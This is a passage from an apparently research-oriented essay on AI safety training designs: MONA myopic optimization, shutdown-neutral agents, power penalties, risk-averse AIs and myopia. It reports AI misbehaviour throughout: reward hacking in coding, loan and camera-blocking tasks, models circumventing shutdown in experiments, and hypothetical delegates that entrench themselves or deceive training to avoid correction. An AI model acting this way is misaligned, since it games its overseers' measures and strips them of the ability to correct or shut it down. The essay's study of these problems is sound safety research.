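In the main experiments, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and approval. They differed only in whether rewards for later steps counted towards earlier steps.

In the coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older language model, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The reward for the program depended on the share of tests it passed. Suppose the problem is to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides. Ten tests that all use such triangles would be correct, and a program that always answered "true" would pass every one.

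Ordinary training led the model to write tests of roughly this kind. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests it had never seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on those tests. This held across ten training runs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, which may have affected what it tried.

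In another task, reviewing simulated loan applications, ordinary training produced a model that secretly used information it was supposed to ignore, while MONA did not.

The third experiment used a much simpler agent on a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. The intended solution is to push in one box, but the agent can hack the task by blocking the camera's view first and then pushing in both. Suppose the intended solution takes 8 moves and the hack takes 25. The intended solution earns 0.92 and the hack earns 1.75, but most of the benefit from blocking the camera comes many moves later.

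The researchers varied the optimization horizon. With perfect approval, an agent that looked one step ahead behaved as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, an intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. But a developer who couldn't recognize the hack would have trouble finding that horizon, because the measured reward goes up when hacking begins.

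Heath (2026) returned to this grid in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In data released by the original team, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath confirmed these figures from that data but did not repeat the full training.

He then replaced the perfect approval with approval learned from examples. One small model estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. An agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity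 to hack, as Heath says, so we can't yet tell whether learned approval is safe or just too weak to teach anything.

### Why the overseer must not wait for the results

If the engineer waited a year to see how the gauges performed before scoring their placement, her approval would depend on the readings. Gauges on sound concrete would perform very well, so the delegate would again have an incentive to choose the placement that produces good readings. In terms of the theorem, a chain of arrows would then run from the action through later events to the approval.

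Farquhar and colleagues found this in practice. In a version of the loan task, they had a frozen model finish the job and used its result as the approval for the first step. The agent being trained couldn't coordinate with its later self, but it learned to word its first step to steer the frozen model, and the hacking came back.

The paper ranks forms of approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest and most restrictive form, the overseer judges whether an action would help if the overseer did the rest of the task. The authors expect that it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, because people can evaluate plans they couldn't have carried out. In the form that depends most on results, the overseer waits until the task is finished and rewards the agent for the outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

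Prediction markets are somewhere in between. Suppose the engineer bases her approval on a market that predicts next year's readings. Traders might notice that the gauges are on sound concrete and correctly predict good readings. The delegate would then get a high score without anyone telling the engineer why. A more accurate market can therefore make her approval worse if it predicts the wrong thing.

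Some hindsight is probably harmless. In the discussion under the blog post, Rohin Shah, a co-author, recommends letting the overseer of an agent using a computer see the immediate result of each click. If the agent opens a restaurant's menu when it should be booking a table, the overseer can approve of going back. But this recommendation doesn't extend to judging a dam repair by its results decades later. Denton and colleagues want developers to train assistants on evidence from months or years of use, and MONA would rule out the most direct way of doing so.

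### What the method gives up

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the coding task, for example, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. A penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this. Flattery in a single reply is also a single-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to detect and usually less dangerous, provided that each step is small enough for the overseer to evaluate and too small to cause unacceptable harm. For a very capable system, the steps might have to be very short.

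The method also loses good strategies that the overseer can't understand, such as the AlphaGo move that Byrnes mentions. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a surprising move that leads to a win is good. When the reward is unreliable, a surprising strategy with a high reward may be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer often can't tell which, so MONA avoids both.

The method also doesn't guarantee that multi-step hacks won't happen. An agent may take the first half of a hack because it looks good at the time, and then be able to complete it. The paper argues that this is much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks, which seems right, but it could not prove a general result. It gives an example in which looking two steps ahead produces a worse total than looking one step ahead.

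In 2025, MONA's developers advised against using it on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak to need it, and recommended better monitoring instead. That advice now looks less secure. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that rewarding agents for success and penalizing only the violations that a monitor detects can teach them to treat safety rules as obstacles. However, Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

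No lab appears to have announced training a released model with MONA. When a commenter asked why companies weren't already using it, Shah declined to speculate about them, but noted that MONA often lowers measured reward. He also said the core team had moved on to other work. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe their wider safety team as now more focused on getting its work into production.

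Ordinary chatbot training already has something in common with MONA, because it rewards single responses that people like. When the people giving the approval don't look far ahead, we should expect roughly what Denton and colleagues call alignment myopia.

### Three overseers for one dam

According to MONA's safety argument, the delegate's foresight is limited to what its overseer can recognize and reward, so a short-sighted overseer will produce a short-sighted delegate. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) offers some evidence that training has this effect. Models rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like an ideal long-range planner, while models rewarded for immediate progress behaved most like a planner that looks one step ahead.

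Suppose the council has a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.93. It is considering the dam repair, which costs 10 and saves 15 a year later, and the project that costs 10 and pays 30 after 20 years. The table gives the delegate's total score for going ahead, which is the overseer's approval minus the cost. Doing nothing scores 0.

| Overseer | Dam repair | 20-year project |
|---|---|---|
| Council, judging this year's decision | −1.6 | −5.8 |
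| Council, judging next year's decision | +2.2 | −1.7 |
| Independent panel with δ = 0.95 and no present bias | +4.3 | +0.8 |

When the council judges this year's decisions, the delegate learns not to repair the dam. Putting the repair into next year's plan scores 2.2, so the delegate learns to propose that instead, and will propose it again next year. Christiano points out that an approval-directed agent is only as stable as its overseer. A commenter on the MONA blog post compared the agent's successive steps to generations that may undo each other's policies. Shah replied that he hoped for little conflict between the steps, but that a bad enough overseer could cause some. This council is probably bad enough, since it approves a plan every year and approves dropping it the next.

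A council that knew its own weakness would do better. It would score a plan it expected to abandon at 0 and a binding contract at 2.2, so the delegate would learn to draft contracts.

The council could act as the overseer itself if poor forecasting were its only problem. MONA allows the agent to explain an action before the overseer scores it, so the delegate could show the councillors what the repair would save. Allowing explanations makes single-step hacking more likely, because a persuasive explanation may raise the score as much as a correct one. Explanations also don't help if the council understands the saving and still prefers to wait.

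The second overseer is the same council, but it scores the delegate's options for next year in advance. The repair then gets a positive score, so the delegate will carry it out next year if the council lets its earlier scores stand. A flood in the meantime could make those scores out of date. The council could reduce this problem by scoring general rules instead of specific actions, such as "repair any crack wider than five millimetres", and measuring the cracks later. It would still reject the 20-year project, because its steady discounting is unchanged. This is the best of the three overseers for anyone who thinks a delegate should hold the council to its own plans and go no further.

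An independent panel would approve both. In approving the project, it would override a preference that the council holds consistently, so the objections to paternalism apply as much here as to a delegate with a higher discount factor of its own. But the patience now belongs to people, whom the council can question, appoint for fixed terms and replace. Because training doesn't reward the delegate for how the project turns out, the delegate has no incentive to protect the panel or itself from dismissal for the project's sake. It does have an incentive to tell the panel whatever earns approval today, and nobody will know for 20 years whether the panel was right about the project.

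### Inspecting the dam for ever

All three overseers reward steps that are only means to something else. An overseer approves of an inspection, for example, only because it helps keep the dam sound. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that training that maximizes such rewards over the long run can have very bad results.

The example has three states. The agent usually waits in an ordinary state, where it earns nothing. Occasionally it reaches an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can move to the goal, which earns a large reward, and then return to the ordinary state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

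Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent waits 100 steps on average to leave the ordinary state. An agent that keeps going round earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designers then mistakenly give 5 points for being in the intermediate state, because it leads to the goal. Staying there earns 5 per step, while going round earns only about 1.03. So the agent stays, and by the designers' real standard it gets −1 per step, the worst possible result. The paper proves that even a slight confusion between what is good in itself and what leads to something good has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. A dam delegate that earned points for every useful inspection could likewise keep inspecting and never make the repair.

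Marklund and colleagues describe a real case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Its reward function, which an earlier team had trained on human feedback, gave a high reward for being near the top, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine people who want an AI system to shut down and reward it for steps toward shutting down. The system could get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

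MONA avoids this trap as long as it optimizes one step at a time, because it then never adds up approval over many steps. In the three-state example, the intermediate state is worth about 97 points more than the ordinary one and the goal about 99 points more, counting everything each state leads to. An agent that compares only these two numbers moves on to the goal. If training gave the same numbers as rewards at every step and maximized their long-run average, the agent would stay in the intermediate state forever. A developer who collected approval scores for MONA and later added them up over a long task, hoping for better performance, could therefore create the problem. The version of MONA with a longer horizon counts the ordinary reward for several steps but the approval only once, at the end.

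The margin in this example is only about 2 points, so a small error by the overseer could still keep the agent where it is. Overseers could instead score each action by how far it falls short of the best available action. A tenth inspection that revealed nothing new would then lose points. Marklund and colleagues cite work showing that such scores, when exact, lead to the right behaviour even with a long horizon, but that agents trained on learned approximations of them did poorly.

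These results concern agents that maximize the reward they are given, so they don't settle whether a system that earned approval for useful steps would come to want those steps for their own sake. Evolution seems to have done something like this to people, who are born wanting food and play even though these are only indirectly related to reproductive success. For the dam delegate, the approved steps would often include raising money, collecting data and keeping access to the sluice gates. If it came to value these in themselves, it would want power even without a long-term plan for using it.

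## Designs that keep long-run aims but weaken the motive for power

With MONA, the overseer looks far ahead so that the delegate doesn't have to. Other researchers would let the delegate care about the dam's condition in fifty years, but weaken whatever makes that concern lead it to want power. Developers could train it to be indifferent to when it stops running, penalize it for gaining power, or make it satisfied with very little. The council could also leave the delegate's aims alone and limit what it can do.

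A design can remove an agent's reason to keep running without weakening its reason to gather resources. Thorstad also points out that an agent can resist shutdown without disempowering people.

### An agent that doesn't mind when it stops

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters until it shuts down. A POST agent can prefer one ten-year trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a ten-year trajectory and a twenty-year one, however good the longer one is.

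Having no preference between a longer and a shorter career differs from valuing them equally. If the delegate valued them equally, one extra success in the longer career would make it prefer that career. A POST agent would still have no preference, no matter how many successes were added. The theorems about shutdown and power-seeking assume that an agent can rank any two outcomes, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its ranking.

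Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if its choice varies at random. When a POST agent can choose its own lifespan, it therefore picks one at random and then does as well as it can in that time.

Agents can rarely choose their lifespan outright, but they can often change the odds of each one. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality, meaning that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring those odds. Suppose a language model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, after which the speech would score 4 out of 10, and a 40% chance of a later one, after which it would score 9. The model can change these odds to 30% and 70%, but the effort would lower the two scores to 3 and 8. An ordinary maximizer would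 do it because the expected score would still rise from 6.0 to 6.5. A neutral agent would leave the odds unchanged because the score would fall for both lifespans.

### Paying less for the same choice

To train such agents, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays the same small game many times and can't tell one run from another. Whenever it repeats a lifespan it has already chosen, it earns less than it would for a different one. In run number i, a coin of value c earns

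λ^(n − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same lifespan, k is the number of lifespans available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a life of that length.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) uses a small grid in which the agent lives for two steps, or three if it presses a button. It can reach a coin worth 2 in the shorter life and a coin worth 4 in the longer one. An ordinary agent learns to press the button every time. DReST removes the larger coin's advantage by dividing by m, so that the best coin for either lifespan counts as 1. If λ is 0.8 and the agent pressed the button in the first two runs, pressing it again earns 0.8 and leaving it alone earns 1.25. Because the agent can't tell which run it is in, it does best by pressing the button at random half the time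 and collecting the best coin it can reach either way.

The original tests used very simple agents, but Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. The DReST agents collected about 74% of the coins available for the lifespan they had chosen, compared with 64% to 67% for ordinary agents. On a neutrality scale from 0 to 1, the DReST agents scored 0.75 to 0.77, the score of an agent that chooses one lifespan about 79% of the time and the other 21%. The ordinary agents scored 0. The ordinary agents did better than the DReST agents on the training grids, and the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely.

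A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In training, the models chose between options such as delivering a policy memo on time and asking for more time to write a better one. Qwen's probability of choosing the longer lifespan fell from 99.5% before training to 49% afterwards.

The harder test used 500 choices like the mayor's speech, which had not appeared in training. Qwen's average probability of giving something up to change the odds fell from 62% before training to 30% after, and Llama's fell from 42% to 23%. The share of cases in which changing the odds was the most likely answer fell from more than half to 1% or less.

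This is encouraging, but 30% is high for a safety measure. An agent that took such opportunities 30% of the time would have about a 97% chance of taking at least one of ten. Llama also generalized too far and tended to avoid changing the odds even when doing so would have improved its score for every lifespan. The tests used multiple-choice questions, which don't show what an agent would do during real work. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a test that is closer to real work. It takes the record of an agent's work, inserts a shutdown request partway through and lets the agent check that the request is genuine.

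### What neutrality costs, and what it leaves alone

A longer life can be better for everyone, because the agent can do more good in it. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutral agents give up this benefit. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent collects 4 and a neutral one averages 3. If the larger coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time and would average 51. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of someone who refuses to pay taxes because they would rather keep the money whether or not they go to jail, ignoring how paying affects the chance of jail.

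Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness isn't the ordinary one. Thornley argues that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, because they behave like agents that are certain they can't change how long they have. Nobody has yet tested this. For the dam, neutrality might be only a small drawback, because the council decides how long its delegate serves and can grant more time when a job needs it. But a neutral delegate wouldn't put resources into its own failing server just to keep itself running. It would maintain the server only if someone asked it to and it valued doing as asked.

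Thorstad also doubts that agents resist shutdown enough to justify the drawbacks. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, telling three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. The models may therefore have been trying to finish their task rather than to survive. This is reassuring about those models, all from 2025, but less so about a future delegate that cares about a job lasting decades.

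Neutrality does almost nothing to weaken the motive to acquire resources. In the earlier example, a resource costs 10 and yields 1 in every later year. A delegate that doesn't discount and expects the council to shut it down after either 15 or 40 years would buy the resource, because it would gain a net 5 in the first case and 30 in the second. It would also have a reason to resist a budget cut, which would leave it worse off whatever its lifespan.

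A neutral agent also doesn't try to keep itself easy to switch off. A steel door that keeps vandals out of the dam's control room may also keep the council out. The delegate would buy the door to stop the vandals and give no weight to whether the council could still get in.

### Charging an agent for power

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) deals more directly with power. The agent has its task and also a set of auxiliary goals, which it never actually pursues. Before each action, it estimates how much the action would change its ability to achieve them. Apart from a scaling factor, it then maximizes

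task reward − λ × average of |Q(act) − Q(do nothing)|

Q is how well the agent could do at an auxiliary goal from then on, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Money and control help with nearly any goal, so gaining them brings a large penalty. The auxiliary goals don't have to be ones anybody wants. In the original gridworld tests, randomly generated goals were enough to make agents cautious, and in later tests in SafeLife, a more complex game, the penalty also reduced unwanted side effects.

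Suppose the resource that costs 10 and yields 1 a year for the dam would be just as useful for every auxiliary goal. With a discount factor of γ throughout, the delegate values buying it at

(1 − λ) × γ/(1−γ) − 10

Without a penalty, the agent buys at any γ above 0.91. With λ = 0.5, it buys only when γ is above about 0.95, and with λ = 1 or more it never buys. A heavy enough penalty removes the motive at every level of patience because the penalty grows with the gain.

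The delegate can still carry out a long project that does more for the dam than for the delegate's own general abilities. Suppose a new spillway also costs 10 and yields 1 a year, but adds only 0.3 a year to the auxiliary goals. At γ = 0.95, the delegate builds it if the weight λ is below about 1.6. A weight between 1 and 1.6 would allow the spillway and rule out the general-purpose resource. But many long projects begin with raising money, hiring people and buying land, all of which would help with most other goals too. No weight would allow a delegate to do these things for the dam while stopping it from doing them for power, so the council would have to supply the money and staff itself.

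The basic method can also understate the change, because it compares acting now with doing nothing for one step, after which the agent could act anyway. The paper gives the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to stay on, with γ = 0.99. Disabling the switch now gives a value of 100, and waiting one step gives 99, because the agent could still disable it at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actually shutting down would make it 100. A delegate could similarly acquire a fund with almost no penalty, because buying it today adds little to what the delegate could achieve by buying it tomorrow.

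The paper's remedy is to simulate several steps ahead, comparing what happens if the AI acts once and then waits with what happens if it only waits. The spillway calculation assumes such a comparison. For a 20-year project, the simulation may have to be accurate for most of that time.

The penalty applies to losses of ability as well as gains. This discourages the agent from breaking things, but a delegate that already controls a large fund would be penalized for handing it back. Penalizing only gains would fix that but give less protection against damage.

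### Content with a little

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which Thornley wrote with the philosopher William MacAskill, accepts that AI systems will probably want resources and tries to change how much they want. Developers would train them to be risk-averse, so that each further dollar matters less than the last. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100. The recommended form of utility is

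u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its expected future pay, and α sets how risk-averse it is. With α = 0.01, $40 has a utility of 0.33 and the gamble 0.32. Since utility can never exceed 1, even control of the universe is worth little more than a few hundred dollars. A sure $70 beats an even chance of getting everything.

Risk aversion is meant to make it cheap to pay a misaligned system not to rebel. Suppose a risk-averse system gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success and puts only a 51% chance on humans keeping a promise to pay. An offer of $394 would be enough. A risk-neutral system with the same doubts about rebellion would want more than half the universe, even if it trusted the offer completely. If the risk-averse system discounts future pay at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. A more patient system that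 discounts at 1% a year would accept about a cent a day, because it gives later wages more weight.

Too much risk aversion creates a different danger. With α above about 0.07, a system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than take a 51% chance of $394. Developers can err a long way toward too little risk aversion, though. At α = 0.000001, the necessary offer is about $3.94 million, which developers could still afford if the system does very valuable work.

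Forethought concedes that it might be better to build systems that don't care about acquiring resources at all, but expects this to be very difficult, partly because many training tasks involve acquiring them. Risk aversion is a way to shape the drive for resources instead of eliminating it.

Alex Mallen's related proposal in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) is to give AI systems what they want when doing so takes few resources. For example, a system that mostly wanted high scores could be given them. Forethought considers compensating systems with points of this kind but prefers real resources. A system that cared about points might also care about something else, and could want unlimited amounts of it.

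### Would a contented agent still want security?

An agent with modest wants can still care a lot about keeping what it has. Suppose a system with α = 0.01 thinks it has a 90% chance of receiving wages worth $394 today. It would give up about $172 of those wages to raise that chance to 99%, while a risk-neutral agent would give up only about $36. Risk aversion therefore discourages large gambles but also makes security more attractive.

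The system could seek security by asking for an enforceable contract or by taking control of the account that pays it. It would prefer the contract as long as it thought honest payment was more likely than a successful seizure. Forethought accepts that this would not hold for a system powerful enough to be almost certain of success. Forethought hopes to make deals with systems before they become that powerful, and to use the work they do to align the more powerful systems that follow.

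A system that also cared about the distant future might have a further motive to take control. Even small actions can have large and unpredictable effects over time, so the system might see cooperation as a gamble, and taking control could reduce that uncertainty. Forethought thinks this motive is very weak and that slightly higher pay would outweigh it.

Patient systems could also save their wages. Forethought replies that risk-averse systems would struggle to grow rich because they would avoid risky investments. Safe investments also grow, but slowly. Ten cents a day, saved at 2% interest for a century, comes to about $11,000. A million copies that pooled their savings would have about $11 billion, far too little to control the world economy. But Forethought suggests paying up to thousands of times more than the minimum, which would increase the savings by the same factor.

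Risk aversion about money may also carry over to whatever the money is for, which is a more awkward problem for the dam council. If a delegate turns money into dam safety at a steady rate, it will be risk-averse about dam safety too. It might then refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help the town but slightly raise the risk of a disastrous flood. Forethought advises companies not to combine such risk aversion with a goal like maximizing welfare, unless respect for rules and instructions constrains it. A delegate whose main aim is the town's long-run welfare comes rather close to that combination.

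### Training for modest wants

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil this attitude in four models with between 9 and 31 billion parameters. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained each model to answer as it would with such a description in its prompt. The training prompts described open-ended decisions and left out the menus of numerical gambles they used in the main test.

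All four models became more risk-averse, Google's two Gemma models much more than Alibaba's two Qwen models. When the researchers changed the test format, the best Qwen models trained on a character description chose the target option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained on worked gambles. On Gemma, training on worked gambles did as well or better. With no menu of options, models trained on worked gambles often bet the whole budget, while the larger Gemma model trained on a character description turned down good bets whenever the choice was close.

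The training was meant to reduce the pull of large fortunes, but the models' stated interest in wealth barely changed. Instead, all four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which was the largest consistent unintended change. These results come from questionnaires, so they are weak evidence about what the models would do. Developers who want a delegate that is patient and has modest wants would need to train and test for both traits.

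### Limits from outside

A council that doubts it can shape its delegate's aims can limit what the delegate can do. It could take advice from the delegate but have people carry it out, keep control of the budget, or appoint the delegate for a year at a time. These limits don't require the delegate to be short-sighted, but they also don't change its motives, so a delegate that wants a bigger fund will still want one.

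A delegate that can only advise gains influence mainly by persuading people, so a patient one has a reason to build trust it can use later. The same is true of a delegate that has to ask the council for money. These limits work best when the people in charge have the time and ability to judge each request. If the delegate produces a hundred good proposals a day, the councillors may well stop reading them. Forethought expects AI systems to be running companies and advising world leaders before long. If so, formal control of the budget might do little to limit the delegate's influence.

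A short operating span gives the council regular chances to dismiss the delegate, but its effect on the delegate's motive for power depends on how the council uses them. Suppose the delegate believes it does 3 more units of good a year than its replacement would, or 2 more if it has to please the council. If the council always renews a delegate that behaves well, continuing to serve is worth 2 units a year. Making itself impossible to dismiss would be worth 3 units a year if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The delegate would therefore try this only if its chance of success was above two-thirds, no matter how patient it was.

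Now suppose the council dismisses its delegate with a 10% chance each year regardless of conduct. A delegate with γ = 0.95 would try to entrench itself if its chance of success were at least 21%, and one with γ = 0.99 if it were at least about 6%. Arbitrary dismissal therefore gives the most patient delegates the least reason to cooperate. Predictable renewal keeps them cooperative, but a council that can dismiss a delegate only for misconduct is less free to change its mind. If dismissal meant being switched off, neutrality about lifespan could help, because a delegate that didn't mind being switched off would have no reason to make this calculation.

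Outside limits can also make payments to a risk-averse system more effective. The limits only have to ensure that the system thinks it is less likely to succeed in seizing power than to be paid, even if a seizure remains possible.

### Written rules that ask for both

Some AI companies' written guidelines for their models combine concern for the long term with restraint about power. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its model Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and not to seek or keep power in unauthorized ways. A delegate following both instructions would argue for the dam repair but wouldn't take money for it without permission. It could still build up a very large fund if the council kept approving the transfers.

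Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, reported by THE Journal in September 2026, addresses the conflict by ranking human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must let a task fail rather than work around the rules. Under such a code, a model could still care about the dam's distant future but would have to let the dam deteriorate if the only alternative was to evade the council's control. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there was no evidence about how well models would follow it.

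The way a company words its rules can affect how well training instils them. Dhoot and colleagues compared statements of character, such as "I am risk-averse", with procedures for handling particular situations. The statements were more effective on all four models, and adding more worked examples usually made the results worse. This suggests that a company should describe a model that cares about the long term and is content with limited power, rather than rely on a long list of forbidden acts. The result leaves open whether such a character would hold when a model had a real opportunity to gain power.

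| Design | Does it allow long-run aims? | Does it remove the motive for resources? | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality about lifespan | Yes, within whatever lifespan the agent has | No, only the motive to pay for a longer life | Yes, in gridworlds and on multiple-choice questions for small language models |
| Attainable utility preservation | Yes, if the project adds little to the agent's general abilities | Yes, if the penalty is heavy enough and the comparison looks far enough ahead | Yes, in gridworlds and a more complex game |
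| Risk aversion in resources | Yes, but the agent may become too cautious about its aim | No, but a small, likely payment can outweigh a large gamble | Yes, on language models' answers to hypothetical choices |
| Advice only, budgets held by the principal, renewable terms | Yes | No, they limit what the agent can do about it | Long used with people, but unproven against very capable AI |
| Written rules | Yes | No, they forbid some ways of acting on it | Partly: training on written descriptions changes models' answers |

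## Whether a short horizon removes dangerous motives

Developers would have little need for these designs if they could build a delegate that had no goals beyond today. That would work only if short-sighted training produced a short-sighted system and that system was safe.

### Training that looks one step ahead

*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, which optimizes a system over a short horizon, from myopic cognition, in which the system is concerned only with the near future. It warns that myopic training may not be enough to produce myopic cognition.

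As in the gold-coin example, a system that cares only about today may earn the same reward as one that cares about the next fifty years. Suppose developers reward the delegate every evening only for the repairs it finished that day. It could still end up acting for the sake of next year in at least six ways.

The delegate could take on a longer horizon by playing a character. Language models learn to imitate people, and most people care about what happens next year. If someone asks the delegate how a famous engineer would run the dam, it might play the part so thoroughly that it pursues the engineer's thirty-year plans. Users already get chatbots to drop some of their trained behaviour by having them play a role.

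A goal with no time limit may also be simpler to learn, since "keep the dam sound" is shorter than "keep the dam sound until midnight tonight".

Selection between systems can favour patience even when their individual training doesn't. Suppose developers run 100 copies of the delegate and, every 50 days, replace the worst half with copies of the best half. Some delegates finish 10 repairs every day, for a total of 500. Others spend every tenth day servicing their equipment and finish 12 repairs on each of the remaining days, for a total of 540. The daily reward discourages servicing, but the delegates that do it come out ahead in the 50-day comparison. In experiments by David Krueger and colleagues, adding an outer loop of this kind sometimes made systems act for later rewards that the inner training ignored. Engineers apply a weaker form of this selection when they try many training settings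 and keep the model that does best over several months. However, this process might spread only a habit of servicing equipment, without any concern for the future.

Trade can also lead a delegate with purely short-term goals to work for someone with long-term ones. A contractor might offer to finish ten repairs today if the delegate signs over next year's contract. The delegate might also strike a bargain with its earlier and later versions that leads it to leave the button alone. Training discourages bargains that lower today's reward, but the contractor's offer would raise it.

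The overseer can also base the reward on predictions about the future, as under MONA. A delegate scored using an engineer's 20-year forecasts does well by making the same forecasts itself. It may do this only to please the engineer, as Hubinger and Carlsmith hope, or because it has come to want a sound dam in 20 years, and either motive would earn the same score.

Hubinger has described a more worrying route, through deception. Suppose the delegate has come to like concrete work and neglects the gates, so it finishes six of the day's ten jobs. If it cares only about today, it will keep doing this until training corrects it. If it also cared about doing concrete work in future decades, it would do all ten jobs now to avoid correction. Its score would rise, so training might favour the longer horizon. Training could give it the right goal instead, but that might take a more complicated change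 than extending the wrong goal's horizon.

Nobody has measured how likely these routes are. Role-play and trade might change the delegate's behavior only in particular situations, while an unlimited goal would affect everything it does.

### Does training push towards long-term goals?

Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that ordinary training barely pushes AI in this direction. His estimate covers only the danger of deceptive alignment in AI capable enough to transform society.

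Training changes a model through many small adjustments, each in the direction that most improves its current performance. Suppose the delegate would have to behave well for 1,000 days before it could safely neglect the gates. Extending its concern from one day to two gives it no reason to behave, because it will still be supervised on both days. The extra concern may even distract it from today's work and lower its score. Only a jump past 1,000 days would make deception worthwhile, and training doesn't usually make such jumps. The delegate would also need to know that it was in training. It has a reason to deceive only if it has both this knowledge and long-term goals, so neither improves its score until the other is in place.

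Wheaton also thinks that models will learn things in a safe order. Before developers train a language model to pursue goals, it has already learned a great deal from text about following instructions and behaving ethically. It therefore has a rough idea of what its developers want, and further training only has to direct it towards that idea. Very long-term goals would be hard to train early on, because developers would need data covering years or decades.

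The argument about small adjustments seems convincing against Hubinger's route. It is weaker against the idea that unlimited goals are simpler, since a goal that never had a time limit doesn't need to be lengthened. Models now reason quite often about how they are being graded, so long-term goals may be the only missing ingredient. Developers have commercial reasons to give models such goals. Carlsmith thinks training a model to pursue long-term goals makes goals that extend past the episode more likely, even if every training episode is short. Wheaton also expects developers to train models to pursue long-term goals, but only after the model has learned what the developers want.

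Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Natural Schemers* that training can amplify scheming in a model that already has certain traits, even when the training doesn't reward scheming.

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) argues that a system punished whenever someone catches it breaking a rule will learn to avoid getting caught. This reason to expect scheming has little to do with time. Shah replied in a comment that every reward covers actions over some limited period, so a system should be motivated to secretly gather power only if doing so benefits it within that period, which is currently short.

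Byrnes answered with the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. The plan covers three times as many years as the boy has lived, so its length can't have come from his experience of rewards. Someone who can imagine the consequences of a plan can find them attractive however far off they are. Byrnes was again talking mainly about future brain-like AI. The boy might also have picked up the idea of a career from adults and stories, in which case he borrowed his long horizon from other people. Language models are trained on far more of those stories than he has heard, so they might borrow long horizons in the same way.

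### Is approval any safer than reward?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that myopic training has much benefit even if it works as intended. He points out that any set of approval scores has an equivalent in ordinary rewards. If M(now) is the approval for the current action and M(next) is the highest approval available at the next step, the equivalent reward for the current action is

R = M(now) − γ × M(next)

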